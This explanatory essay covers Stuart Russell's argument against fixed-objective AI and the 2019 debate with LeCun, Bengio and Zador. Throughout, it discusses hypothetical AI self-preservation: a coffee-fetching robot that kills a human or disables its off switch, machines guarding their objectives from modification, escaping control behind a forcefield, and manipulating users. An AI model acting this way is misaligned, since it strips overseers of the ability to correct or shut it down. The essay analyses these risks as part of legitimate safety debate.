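# How leading AI researchers responded to Stuart Russell's case against fixed-objective AI

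## What Russell claimed and what he proposed

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Since 2014 he has argued publicly that the field of artificial intelligence rests on a mistake. Its researchers build machines that pursue whatever objective people write down, and Russell holds that such machines become dangerous as their capabilities increase, because people cannot write down everything they care about. He proposes building machines that serve people's preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. He presented this argument to general readers in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which Viking published on 8 October 2019. Some of the best-known researchers in the field had begun to respond to him before the book came out.

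Russell's standing affected how other AI researchers heard him. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook from which a large share of students learn the subject. When Russell (2017) gave a TED talk on three principles for building AI, the organisers' profile of him called the book "the standard text in AI" and said it was used at more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries. In 2014 the loudest warnings about AI had come from outside the field, from the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Researchers could dismiss those warnings as the worries of people who had never built an AI system. Russell was harder to dismiss because he had co-written the textbook, which teaches the approach he came to call a mistake.

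Russell's case first drew wide notice in a debate on Edge, a website that publishes conversations among scientists and writers. On 14 November 2014 Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, a long talk in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier likened the fear of superhuman machines to a religion (Lanier, 2014). He thought the real danger lay in the device that does the harm, because if cheap killer drones spread, it would make little difference whether teenagers or an algorithm steered them. Edge invited replies, and Russell contributed an essay called "Of Myths and Moonshine". By 8 December the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that Russell advised, had summarised the essay in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (CSER, 2014).

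The word "moonshine" in the title comes from Ernest Rutherford, who used it in September 1933 to dismiss the hope of atomic power. The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used the story against colleagues who thought dangerous AI was centuries away. He argued that concern didn't require proof that AI would end the world, only "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". He also rejected many of the fears common at the time, such as those based on crude extrapolation from faster chips or the idea that machines would wake up one day and turn evil, and kept an argument about objectives.

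### The diagnosis

Russell calls his target the standard model of AI. In *If We Succeed*, a later essay that is probably his clearest short statement, Russell (2022) describes it as a division of labour in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. A route planner receives a destination and a cost to minimise. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function, which is a rule that scores each outcome, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. He points out that control theorists, statisticians and economists work in the same way, with costs, losses and welfare in place of rewards. In all these cases the objective is fixed, meaning that the machine treats it as complete and certain.

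Russell's argument starts from the fact that people give machines such objectives. All the trouble comes from what those people specify. The machine doesn't need to be conscious, and it doesn't develop wishes of its own.

People, however, leave things out of the objectives they write. This is the oldest part of the case. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016, with Russell as last author) traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure they put the right purpose into a machine they cannot easily interfere with. The paper also gives the examples of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and a vacuum-cleaning robot from Russell and Norvig's textbook. The robot earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to clean up some dirt, dump it on the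 floor and clean it up again.

The vacuum robot example is humorous, but in his 2014 essay Russell gives a more general reason to expect bad results. If an objective covers only some features of the world, a machine optimising it will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so doesn't lower its score. For example, if a car's software scores a journey only on arrival time, it will sacrifice any amount of passenger comfort or pedestrian safety to save a second, whereas a taxi driver considers pedestrians without being told to.

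An incomplete objective does more harm when the optimiser is stronger. It does no harm on a chess board, because the program can't affect anything outside the board. In the world, a weak machine with a bad objective is a nuisance, while a strong one finds strange and extreme solutions that a weak one would miss. In a later answer on Edge, Russell said that a machine that is better at making decisions does not necessarily make better decisions. A machine whose only objective is to make paper clips might invent astonishing technology to turn all available matter into them, but the decision to do so would still be stupid.

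He was more cautious about this step than his critics tended to notice. In the same answer he conceded that nobody yet understood to what extent greater capability magnifies a small error in the objective. By 2022 he had mostly dropped this caution, writing that the standard model makes it "almost inevitable" that machines with misaligned objectives take control.

Russell explains the last step, the one that sounds most like science fiction, with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Nobody has programmed it to value its own survival, but if somebody switches it off halfway to the café, no coffee arrives. Plans in which it stays on therefore score better than plans in which it doesn't, and a plan that includes disabling the off switch may score better still. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying switched on is an instrumental subgoal, something the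 robot pursues only because it helps with the coffee.

The coffee argument applies to almost any other errand, because the robot has to be running to complete it. More money, computing power and room to act would also help with most errands. The textbook repeats a speculation by Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build computers for the search. Instrumental convergence is the general claim that very different final goals lead to the same few subgoals, including self-preservation and gathering resources. In 2014 the argument for this was informal, and later mathematical work attached conditions to it.

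Russell credits the idea to Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made it widely known, and before him to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, Omohundro (2007) wrote that he expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to try to improve themselves, protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification. He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

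That qualification is easy to miss. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a sceptical post on a Utrecht University blog, takes Omohundro to mean that the kinds of AI systems that already exist will always treat their goals as justifying any means. Omohundro's summary describes how advanced systems will behave by default. It allows that designers can counteract the drives and leaves open how hard that would be, which became much of what Russell and his critics disputed.

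### The remedy

In his 2014 essay, Russell wrote that the field should change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values", but he said almost nothing about how. His later Edge answer sketches a method in which the machine starts with very broad beliefs about what people might value and is averse to risk. Such a machine can be expected to consult people at length, and read their history and literature, before it does anything serious. Two papers from Berkeley in 2016 developed the idea in detail, and *Human Compatible* reduces it to three principles. Russell addresses these principles to the people who design machines and does not intend them as rules for the machine's code.

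Under the first principle, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which Russell defines broadly to include everything a person might care about, however far in the future. The machine should satisfy these preferences without sharing them. A robot that watches its owner every morning will learn that the owner wants coffee, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark, nobody wants a robot that wants coffee. Russell also has no master list of values in mind. When a writer for the magazine Noema objected that humanity has never agreed on one conception of the good life, Russell answered, in the magazine's *Human-Compatible AI*, that nobody he knew in the field planned to put a single universal set of values into a machine.

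The second principle is that the machine starts out uncertain about what the preferences are. It must give every logically possible preference some probability, however small, because it can never learn a preference from evidence if it ruled that preference out at the start.

The third makes human behaviour the main source of that evidence, including choices, commands, requests, permissions and even doing nothing. Behaviour also includes teaching, which the first of the Berkeley papers addresses. An existing technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's reward function by observing the person's actions, but it assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead describe a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what earns it.

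One of their examples involves paper clips and staples. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot, working alone, makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A person who values a staple at 0.51 and a paper clip at 0.49 would make two staples if there were no robot to consider. But a robot that starts with no idea of the person's preferences, and assumes the person made whatever was worth most to them, will conclude only that a paper clip is worth between 0 and 0.5. It will use the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The person does better to make one staple and one paper clip. That is worth 0.02 less in the first round, but it gives the robot a more accurate picture of the person's preferences and gains about 4 in the second. The human teaches and the robot learns because they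 share a reward, without being told to do so.

Russell says explicitly that uncertainty about human preferences changes a machine's behaviour only if the machine can still get evidence about those preferences while it runs. If it can never learn more about what people want, it may as well average over the possibilities and treat the average as a fixed objective, and it will behave exactly as it would under the standard model.

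An attempt to switch the machine off is evidence of that kind. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which the same four researchers posted in November 2016 and presented at a conference the following year, describes a robot that believes, without certainty, that its plan would please a particular person. It can act at once, or it can announce the plan and leave its off switch working. If the person lets it go ahead, the plan was good and the robot has lost nothing by asking. If the person reaches for the switch, the plan was bad, and a robot whose sole aim is the person's benefit does better by stopping. So it has a reason to leave the switch working. A robot that is already certain of its objective learns nothing when the person reaches for the switch, so a working switch only adds the risk that the person presses it by mistake. This reasoning depends on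 the person being a fairly good judge, and the paper gives a toddler alone in a self-driving car as an exception.

Russell acknowledges that the scheme is unfinished. People often act against their own preferences. A chess player who blunders did not want to lose, and a machine that assumed otherwise would learn the wrong preferences. Preferences also change, and a machine might nudge them towards something easier to satisfy. Different people want incompatible things. Finally, a sound design does not stop somebody else from building an unsafe machine, and Russell admits he is less hopeful about that problem.

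### Two claims

Russell's diagnosis is that fixed objectives become dangerous in capable machines, and his remedy is to make machines uncertain about human preferences. He usually presents the two together, and readers have often responded to them together, but neither depends on the other. The publication history shows this, since he published the diagnosis nearly complete in 2014 and the remedy in usable form only in 2016.

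Someone can accept that incomplete objectives endanger people and still prefer a different solution, such as hard limits on what the machine may do, or machines that have no goals. Conversely, an engineer who finds the talk of lost control absurd may still want a household robot that learns its owner's habits and asks before it throws anything away. Russell has appealed to such engineers from the beginning, arguing that domestic robots and self-driving cars will need a good grasp of human values to sell.

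General agreement with Russell is therefore weak evidence that a researcher accepts his two claims. In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter in favour of research on "robust and beneficial" AI and was the first to sign it. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), an interview from that April, reports that thousands of people had signed since. The letter includes the sentence "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do," which a researcher could endorse while doubting both of Russell's claims.

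Russell's diagnosis also combines a modest claim with a bolder one. The modest claim is that an agent with a badly written objective will do the wrong thing, a problem familiar from ordinary management. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Steven Kerr's 1975 paper "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B", which is about people and organisations. An employer who discovers a foolish bonus scheme can withdraw it, but the bolder claim is that a sufficiently capable machine would have a reason to stop people from withdrawing a bad objective. Russell's argument for this relies on the example of the coffee robot.

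## The 2019 exchange between LeCun, Russell, Bengio and Zador

Russell and Yann LeCun had already argued over the coffee robot before their Facebook debate in the autumn of 2019. LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, had pioneered the kind of neural network behind most image recognition. In March 2019 he had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. He had long told reporters that robots would not rise up against people, because nobody would build drives like hunger or self-preservation into them. In a 2017 Vanity Fair article about Elon Musk's campaign against dangerous AI, Russell called this view "simply and mathematically false". He said any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself, so a robot fetching coffee would kill a person who threatened it. He added that people had explained this to LeCun "in very simple terms".

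LeCun took the remark as an insult. Two and a half years later he was still quoting it as proof that Russell had called him stupid, although the passage he quoted doesn't contain the word. The claim in that passage is broader than the one Russell went on to defend on Facebook, since it covers every goal and every threat.

### The article

On 26 September 2019 LeCun and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece on Scientific American's blog network. They argue that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. In their view, intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply any. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which built survival instincts into even the simplest nervous systems. AI never went through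 that process, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for it to have a survival instinct or to want power. They suspect that people make the mistake because humans' primate ancestors used intelligence to climb the social ranks.

They offer two other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Males of both species do fight over mates, so Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They worry more about new kinds of warfare, the loss of jobs and growing inequality than about AI seeking dominance. Even in the worst case, they write, robots would stay under human command.

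The male elephants are awkward evidence for this. They fight for rank because only the strongest get to mate, so dominance is a means to something else they want, as Russell expects it to be in machines. Evolution can produce a survival instinct, but behaviour that looks like one can have other sources. Russell also agrees with the article's main distinction between intelligence, which is a means, and goals, which come from somewhere else. His coffee robot has no survival instinct, but it would protect itself for the sake of its task. Zador and LeCun discuss HAL, Skynet and Asimov's First Law of Robotics, but they never mention this argument.

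### The toy model and LeCun's five replies

LeCun linked to the article on Facebook, and the argument took place in the comments. The surviving text is a copy that Ben Pace posted on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk, as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). Pace tidied the formatting, corrected some typos and offered to make changes for anyone he had quoted.

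A commenter named Elliot Olds was the first to raise the missing argument. He wrote that the people who worry most about AI think power and survival help with almost any final goal. For example, a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown and try to become more powerful, unless its builders did something special to prevent it. Olds said he had never seen LeCun address this argument.

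Russell answered before LeCun did. He described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices over time made up of states, actions, the chances of moving between states, and rewards. In it, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan includes pressing the button, even though the robot feels no hatred and has no survival instinct. Russell said LeCun had no way to address the point because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

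A simple example shows why Russell was so sure. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a one in a thousand chance of switching the robot off before it gets the coffee. The robot's expected reward is 0.999 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. The model has no penalty for pressing the button, so any gain makes pressing it the better choice.

The same arithmetic shows which assumptions would change the answer. Let p be the chance that the human switches off the robot, r the risk that pressing the button leads to the robot never delivering the coffee, perhaps because other people come after it, and K the penalty that the designers subtract for harming anyone. Pressing is then worth 1 − r − K and leaving the human alone is worth 1 − p, so the robot presses only if p is greater than r + K. Russell had set r and K to zero. Much of what LeCun and Zador said next amounts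 to a claim that in any real case r or K would be large enough to keep the robot from pressing the button.

In a second string of comments, Bengio, who led the AI institute Mila in Montreal, asked LeCun for his response to Russell's point. LeCun gave five:

- The robot's interest in survival ends with its task. Once it has brought the coffee, anyone can turn it off.
- Only somebody "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, meaning extra parts of the objective that penalise or forbid harmful acts.
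- Only an incompetent designer would leave out a way to add new terms when the machine did something bad that nobody had foreseen. Education and laws do this for people.
- Physics limits every machine, and a machine's size and needs leave it open to attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
- A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would always win with similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

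LeCun then quoted the Vanity Fair passage and said he understood instrumental convergence. He thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where engineers were clever enough to build super-intelligent machines but foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

LeCun was right that, at least in Russell's model, the robot has no reason to avoid being turned off once its task is done. After it delivers the coffee, there is no more reward to collect. But the robot presses the button before the coffee arrives, and Olds's stock-market machine has a task that never ends. The safeguard term also works in the toy model, even if it is small. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of shutdown, any penalty above 0.001 stops the robot from pressing the button.

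Zador also questioned whether killing the human was the best solution in the model. He argued that a robot of limited power would take a considerable risk by killing people, who would retaliate or build well-armed "protector robots" solely to stop other robots from killing humans. An omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Zador guessed that the scenarios in which killing all humans was the best strategy were "close to a set of measure 0", meaning that their probability was close to zero.

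Russell replied sarcastically, thanking Zador for clearing up that 2+2 isn't 4, since the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. Russell's claim was about one MDP, and it was true there. He found the armed protectors "frankly terrifying", though he supposed the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, would approve. He added that a robot that stops anyone from ever switching it off is one of the things he was trying to avoid.

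Zador meant the forcefield as a reassurance, but the example supports much of Russell's case, because a robot behind a forcefield has escaped human control without killing anyone. In the arithmetic above, the robot incurs no penalty for harm, because it harms nobody, and runs little risk of being switched off, because nobody can reach the switch. A safeguard term that forbids only killing would therefore push the robot towards the forcefield.

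Zador then offered what he considered a better analogy. If the problem is to find two numbers that add up to 4, the killer coffee robot is like the answer 642 and −638, which is correct but neither natural nor likely. He thought people fix on killing because it is one of their own usual solutions, though it is fairly rare in nature. Russell didn't respond. One possible reply is that all pairs of numbers adding up to 4 are equally good, so nothing favours the strange pair, whereas in Russell's MDP the robot earns strictly more by pressing the button than by leaving the human alone. Zador's analogy still raises a question the MDP can't settle, which is whether a system trained in the real world would find such a plan.

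LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but he saw no reason anyone would leave out the brakes. He argued that simple terms in the objective would prevent the behaviour Russell feared, and that the other points on his list were a fallback in case those terms somehow failed. He added that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives, since otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate.

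### Why would anyone build it?

Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics, wrote more gently that it would be odd to design a robot that could fetch coffee and kill people without also giving it priorities that put a life above coffee. She accepted that value alignment (making a machine's objective match what people want) was still a research problem, but she assumed that designers would include it.

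Richard Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gave Rossi two reasons for doubt: there are too many caveats for anyone to write each one into an objective, and companies have strong incentives to sell AI before they have made it safe enough. Russell went further. To the question of why anyone would build machines that don't share people's values, he replied, "That's what we are doing, all the time." He called this the standard model and referred Rossi to the textbook.

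Russell gave three examples. Social media companies selected content to maximise clicks. Google trained its photo-labelling software to minimise the total number of errors, as if all errors were equally bad. In 2015 the programmer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. Fossil-fuel companies maximise profit, an example Russell credited to the inventor Danny Hillis. He saw no hope of working out the right values in advance and installing them in a machine, and wrote that "we need to change the way we do AI."

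Bengio then summarized the debate. In his account, LeCun and Zador said that people would be stupid to give machines an instinct for dominance. Russell answered that the danger could arise without one, from imperfect alignment and from subgoals that the machine sets itself. LeCun and Zador replied that people would be stupid not to program in something like laws of robotics. Russell worried that a gap would always remain between what people want and what the machine pursues, and that a sufficiently powerful AI could exploit it, as powerful corporations exploit gaps in the law. Bengio guessed from the joke about the NRA that Russell's answer on defensive robots was that they would carry weapons and might have misaligned values themselves. Russell neither confirmed nor corrected this guess.

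Bengio saw the main question as whether people can handle misaligned values. He wasn't sure, but thought it reasonable to expect that they would learn. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell would not accept even the remaining risk. Neither LeCun nor Zador had given a number, and neither took up this one. LeCun later said he saw no "high risk" of accidentally building an existential threat, which does not rule out a low one.

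If Bengio's guess was right, much of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. About 7.7 billion people were alive in 2019, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of everyone dying would mean an expected 7.7 million deaths. Someone almost as confident as LeCun could therefore still want a large research programme.

Bengio also raised a concern that did not depend on superintelligence. Even if engineers learned to build safe machines, somebody might release a dangerous one out of stupidity or greed for power. He thought AI made this danger worse because it could concentrate power in one person or organisation.

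Rossi said she was more optimistic than Russell about value alignment, and expected a combination of symbolic reasoning and machine learning to bring researchers closer to a solution. Both wanted machines that respect human values, but Rossi thought engineers could build those values in once they knew how, while Russell thought engineers would never finish specifying them and shouldn't design machines as though they had.

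Zador accepted much of Bengio's summary, including the statement that nobody had solved value alignment. He agreed that new technologies have large unintended effects, citing social media, which had disrupted politics in ways that surprised him. He still considered killer robots a distraction from more serious problems, although he allowed that they might serve as a metaphor for all the frightening possibilities.

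### Laws, children and judges

LeCun objected to Bengio's summary, saying that the problem was not new. He argued that people have corrected each other's values for millennia. Parents teach children how to behave, and laws add a term to each person's objective, so that a thief who expects punishment acquires the subgoal of not stealing. Societies do the same to corporations and governments, which LeCun counted as superhuman entities. He admitted that correcting these entities sometimes fails, and called that failure "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI".

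He expected machines to be easier to correct than people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while laws can only influence people through rewards and punishments. He thought part of that objective should also be trainable, so that the people in charge of a machine could teach it to behave without rewriting its code. He also rejected Bengio's military picture of the defensive machines, comparing them instead to a police force with authority over other AI systems but not over humans.

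Bengio agreed that people have much more control over machines than over one another, and he liked the idea of teaching values through learning instead of fixed rules. But he could not rule out future systems intelligent enough to stop people from setting the systems' objectives. LeCun answered that if people can build machines like that, they can build equally powerful machines to set the objectives, "sort of like the discriminator in GANs".

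A GAN, or generative adversarial network, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces fake photographs, for example, and the discriminator judges whether each picture is real or fake. Bengio, whose group introduced GANs in 2014, replied that learned judges tend to be biased. Some reinforcement learning systems contain a critic, a component that learns to estimate how well things are going. Researchers use its estimate only as a baseline that makes learning less noisy, and avoid using it as the objective. A generator that trains against a discriminator that has stopped learning will collapse into producing only one kind of output, unless something in the training rewards variety.

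This was the best technical argument in the thread. The frozen discriminator is a fixed objective, and the generator learns to produce only what the discriminator scores most highly, so Bengio had found a small case of Russell's diagnosis in everyday machine learning. His argument also weakens the hope that one AI can supply another's values, because the errors of the AI supplying the values become the other's target. It doesn't rule this out, since both networks in a working GAN keep learning. LeCun, who didn't reply, could have argued that the judge would keep learning too.

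In the same comment Bengio said he liked Russell's approach, which treats the problem as a matter of uncertainty as well as objectives. He said a machine should act conservatively, avoiding actions that might hurt people according to its own uncertain estimate of the consequences. This is close to Russell's remedy, but Russell wants the machine to be uncertain about what people prefer, whereas Bengio described one that is uncertain about what its actions will do. Such a machine could still be sure, and wrong, about which results are good.

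### Facebook and the fossil-fuel companies

LeCun unintentionally gave Russell his best example when he used Facebook to show how quickly people can correct an objective. He wrote that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the exchange. It had also limited clickbait and given more weight to what friends shared. He thought mistakes were normal in a new technology, and pointed out that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts.

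Russell replied that this supported his own argument, since Facebook had changed the objective because it was the wrong one. LeCun had said that people would have to be extremely stupid to put a wrong objective into a super-powerful machine. Russell answered that Facebook's platform wasn't super-smart but was super-powerful, because a large part of humanity spent hours a day on it, and that Facebook had still given it the wrong objective. "QED," he wrote. He was glad that the company had been able to reset the objective, but he assumed that the platform was still optimising a fixed objective inside a corporation that maximises another one, profit, and he concluded that people can't switch it off.

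LeCun found the story unremarkable because, in his view, bad side effects emerge and people take measures. He and Russell agreed on the facts, and each could cite them as support. People had noticed the harm and changed the formula, as LeCun predicted, but they had also run the wrong formula for years on a very large population, and only the company could change it. After the thread ended, people continued to argue about whether the new formula was any better.

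Russell's example of climate change was more effective. LeCun had written that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked who had designed climate change, which many people regard as an existential threat or close to one. He wrote that people had created the corporation for other purposes and that it maximises a fixed objective. He added that fossil-fuel companies had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and planned a campaign that outwitted everybody else, so they won in the real world even though they lost the academic argument.

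LeCun never answered this, and he would have found it hard to, because he had already said that failures to align corporations and governments were a more immediate existential threat than AI. Nobody designs those failures, so either accidents can threaten humanity or misaligned corporations don't, and he had denied both. He could reasonably have objected that companies are a poor model for machines because they are made of people with their own motives, but nobody made that objection.

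Russell used the same comparison to explain his remedy briefly. He equated the harm a machine does to whatever its objective omits with what economists call an externality, the damage that a company's accounts leave out. Governments can measure pollution and tax it, but manipulation of what people want and believe is much harder to price. Uncertainty about objectives suggests instead a "minimally invasive" policy, in which the machine leaves alone the parts of the world whose value is unclear to it. He advised against using reinforcement learning with a fixed objective in any system that deals with people, because the learner will learn to manipulate them.

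### Machines that nobody had built yet

LeCun wrote that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI, they were all "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell called one of LeCun's arguments, apparently this one, very weak. He said that Omohundro and the others who had written about instrumental goals were worried about any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, which covered nearly all existing AI. He argued that people don't need to know how a future machine will become better at reaching its objective to see that the result would be a problem, so they shouldn't build machines of this kind.

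LeCun disputed that existing systems fit Russell's description. He wrote that engineers train them in advance to optimise an objective, and that they then carry out the task without regard to that objective, so they can't spontaneously depart from what they learned. He added that, outside games and simple simulations, nobody had a good design for a machine that invents new strategies to reach an objective in the real world. That was a fair description in 2019 but is now out of date. His more general point still holds, that an objective engineers use to train a system differs from a goal the system pursues when it runs. Russell's phrase "optimises a fixed objective" covers both.

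In his last comment, LeCun listed what he thought they might agree on. People can't predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change, and people must change them whenever bad effects appear. People should also be able to adjust the finer points of an objective through simple interaction, without programming, much as parents educate children. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that had a bad objective, was powerful enough to threaten humanity, and "(somehow)" couldn't be modified.

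The list is a substantial concession to Russell. Its first item is close to the modest half of his diagnosis, that people will get objectives wrong, and teaching a machine by interaction resembles the learning in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game of paper clips and staples. But Russell's argument explained LeCun's "somehow". Someone who comes to rewrite the coffee robot's objective threatens the coffee as much as someone who comes to switch the robot off, so in the toy model the robot has the same reason to stop both. Omohundro had predicted in 2007 that advanced systems would guard their goals against modification, and Russell mentioned him by name in the thread, yet neither Russell nor anyone else put this point to LeCun. It was the most direct answer to the claim LeCun relied on most, that people can always correct the objective later.

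Bengio came nearest to Russell's position, and his comment is the last in Pace's copy of the exchange. He wrote that when only weak humans had misaligned values, the damage stayed limited and local. He argued that more powerful agents can exploit misalignment more easily and that their mistakes do more damage, perhaps enough to threaten all of society, with little warning and little time to react. He wasn't alarmed in 2019, and told another commenter that such machines were "not for tomorrow". In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that he had begun to take catastrophic risk seriously about three years earlier. The magazine reported that LeCun still saw no such danger in current systems.

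### What nobody answered

Neither side answered all of the other's arguments. Nobody responded to LeCun's claim that physical limits would keep any machine vulnerable, or to his observation that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. Russell answered the proposal for a specialised defender with a joke. When he discussed safeguard terms, he gave examples of people who had got objectives wrong. Those examples show that such mistakes happen, but not that they would happen with a machine whose builders knew it was dangerous. LeCun never said what a safeguard term would contain, and he called such terms simple even though Zador's forcefield example had just shown how a robot might satisfy one and still escape control.

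Russell's remedy, building machines that are uncertain about human objectives, hardly came up, although it was the main idea of the book he was about to publish. He mentioned uncertainty in only one comment and mainly told the others what not to build. Bengio approved of the idea, but LeCun, Zador and Rossi didn't comment on it. The exchange is therefore good evidence of how LeCun and Zador received Russell's diagnosis, but it contains almost nothing about what they thought of his solution.

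Pace copied the thread to LessWrong on 4 October, four days before *Human Compatible* came out. It would have been hard to find again on Facebook, and one reader later said he would never have come across it there. GreaterWrong (2019), an alternative site for reading the forum, lists the post with 221 points and 61 comments. The forum's moderators promoted it, and nearly forty later posts and comments link to it. Its audience there mostly agreed with Russell already, and many of the comments express exasperation with LeCun.

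*Fetch The Coffee!*, a LessWrong post from the end of October 2019, finds LeCun's defence weak as he gave it and tries to build a stronger one. It argues that in an MDP, "fetch the coffee" is only a name for a reward, and killing the human only a name for pressing a button. A machine that could act on the English sentence would have to work out whose coffee it was, how much to bring, and that a downloaded picture of a cup wouldn't do. It would be strange if such a machine then counted a delivery that killed somebody as a success. A generally intelligent machine might therefore have some safeguards without anyone designing them. It would also have to be uncertain about what the request meant, which brings it close to Russell's own proposal.

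A good reply to the post was that such a machine's objective is something like satisfying requests, rather than fetching coffee. If its designers have defined that objective badly, the machine may fetch the coffee perfectly and do damage elsewhere, for example by breeding creatures whose requests are easy to satisfy.

Alex Turner, who was trying to prove mathematical results about instrumental convergence when the thread appeared, delivered the harshest verdict. In LessWrong's annual review of posts from 2019, he called the debate "really, really confused". He often agreed with Russell and Bengio and thought that LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points, but in his view all four had missed the question they should have been arguing about. They should have asked how probable it is that seeking power is the best strategy, given a particular environment and a view of which objectives a machine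 might have. Somebody worried about training could instead ask how probable it is that a machine learns to seek power. Russell's toy MDP shows that there is a case where seeking power is the best strategy. LeCun's orangutans show that some intelligent creatures don't seek power, but not that engineers would end up building machines like them. Neither example shows how common such cases are, and Turner went on to prove theorems intended to measure this.

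Turner is a little unfair to Zador, whose "measure 0" was a claim about probability. Zador's mistake was to estimate only how often killing everyone would be the best plan. Russell was also worried about machines that merely make sure nobody can turn them off. Bengio gave the only other numerical estimate, 99.9%.

The review's voters sided with Turner, and the most established among them ranked the debate 115th of 116 posts. Turner has since changed his mind about part of his approach. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as a statement of a machine's goal, because in training the reward mostly determines how the system's internal workings change. LeCun had made a similar distinction on Facebook, saying that systems trained in advance carry out their tasks without regard to the objective, but nobody replied.

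## LeCun's case that bad objectives can be corrected

At the end of the 2019 exchange, LeCun granted that people will give machines bad objectives but insisted that people can change those objectives. He has defended that position ever since, often rudely. In June 2023 he called talk of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, Fortune).

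LeCun treats a misaligned objective as an engineering fault like any other. Engineers almost never specify a complicated machine correctly the first time. They build a version, watch what goes wrong and revise it, and they don't need to foresee every fault as long as each one shows up while it is still small. On this view, people need to notice a bad objective and change it before it does irreparable damage. LeCun expects that they will, because machines improve gradually, and a bad objective should cause trouble in a weak machine before anybody installs it in a strong one.

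LeCun usually compares AI to aviation. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarizes a talk in which he described future systems as safe by construction, with a level of risk like that of air travel after careful engineering and regulation. He also said he thought human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, so his calm doesn't depend on it being far away.

The history of jet aircraft supports LeCun's view that faults can be corrected, but it also shows that the first correction can miss the cause. On 10 January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air near Elba. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers made dozens of modifications to cover every cause they could think of, and the aircraft returned to service on 23 March. Another broke up on 8 April. Tests in a water tank then showed that the cabin was failing from metal fatigue, and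 engineers fixed the fault for good. They got a second try because a bad aeroplane kills a limited number of people.

### Objective-driven AI

In 2019 LeCun complained that nobody had even the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI. In June 2022 he published one in a position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". According to Wollowski (2024), LeCun wants machines that learn more like animals, can reason and plan, and act on built-in objectives instead of external rewards. He now calls the approach objective-driven AI.

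The machine works in a loop. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an "actor" proposes a sequence of actions. A world model, which the machine has learned mostly by observation, predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores them. The actor then adjusts the sequence to lower the score before the machine acts. LeCun (2024) points out in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, that this is the same procedure as model predictive control, which engineers have long used to run industrial plants. The main difference, according to Dawid and LeCun (2023) in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, is that here the machine learns its model of the world.

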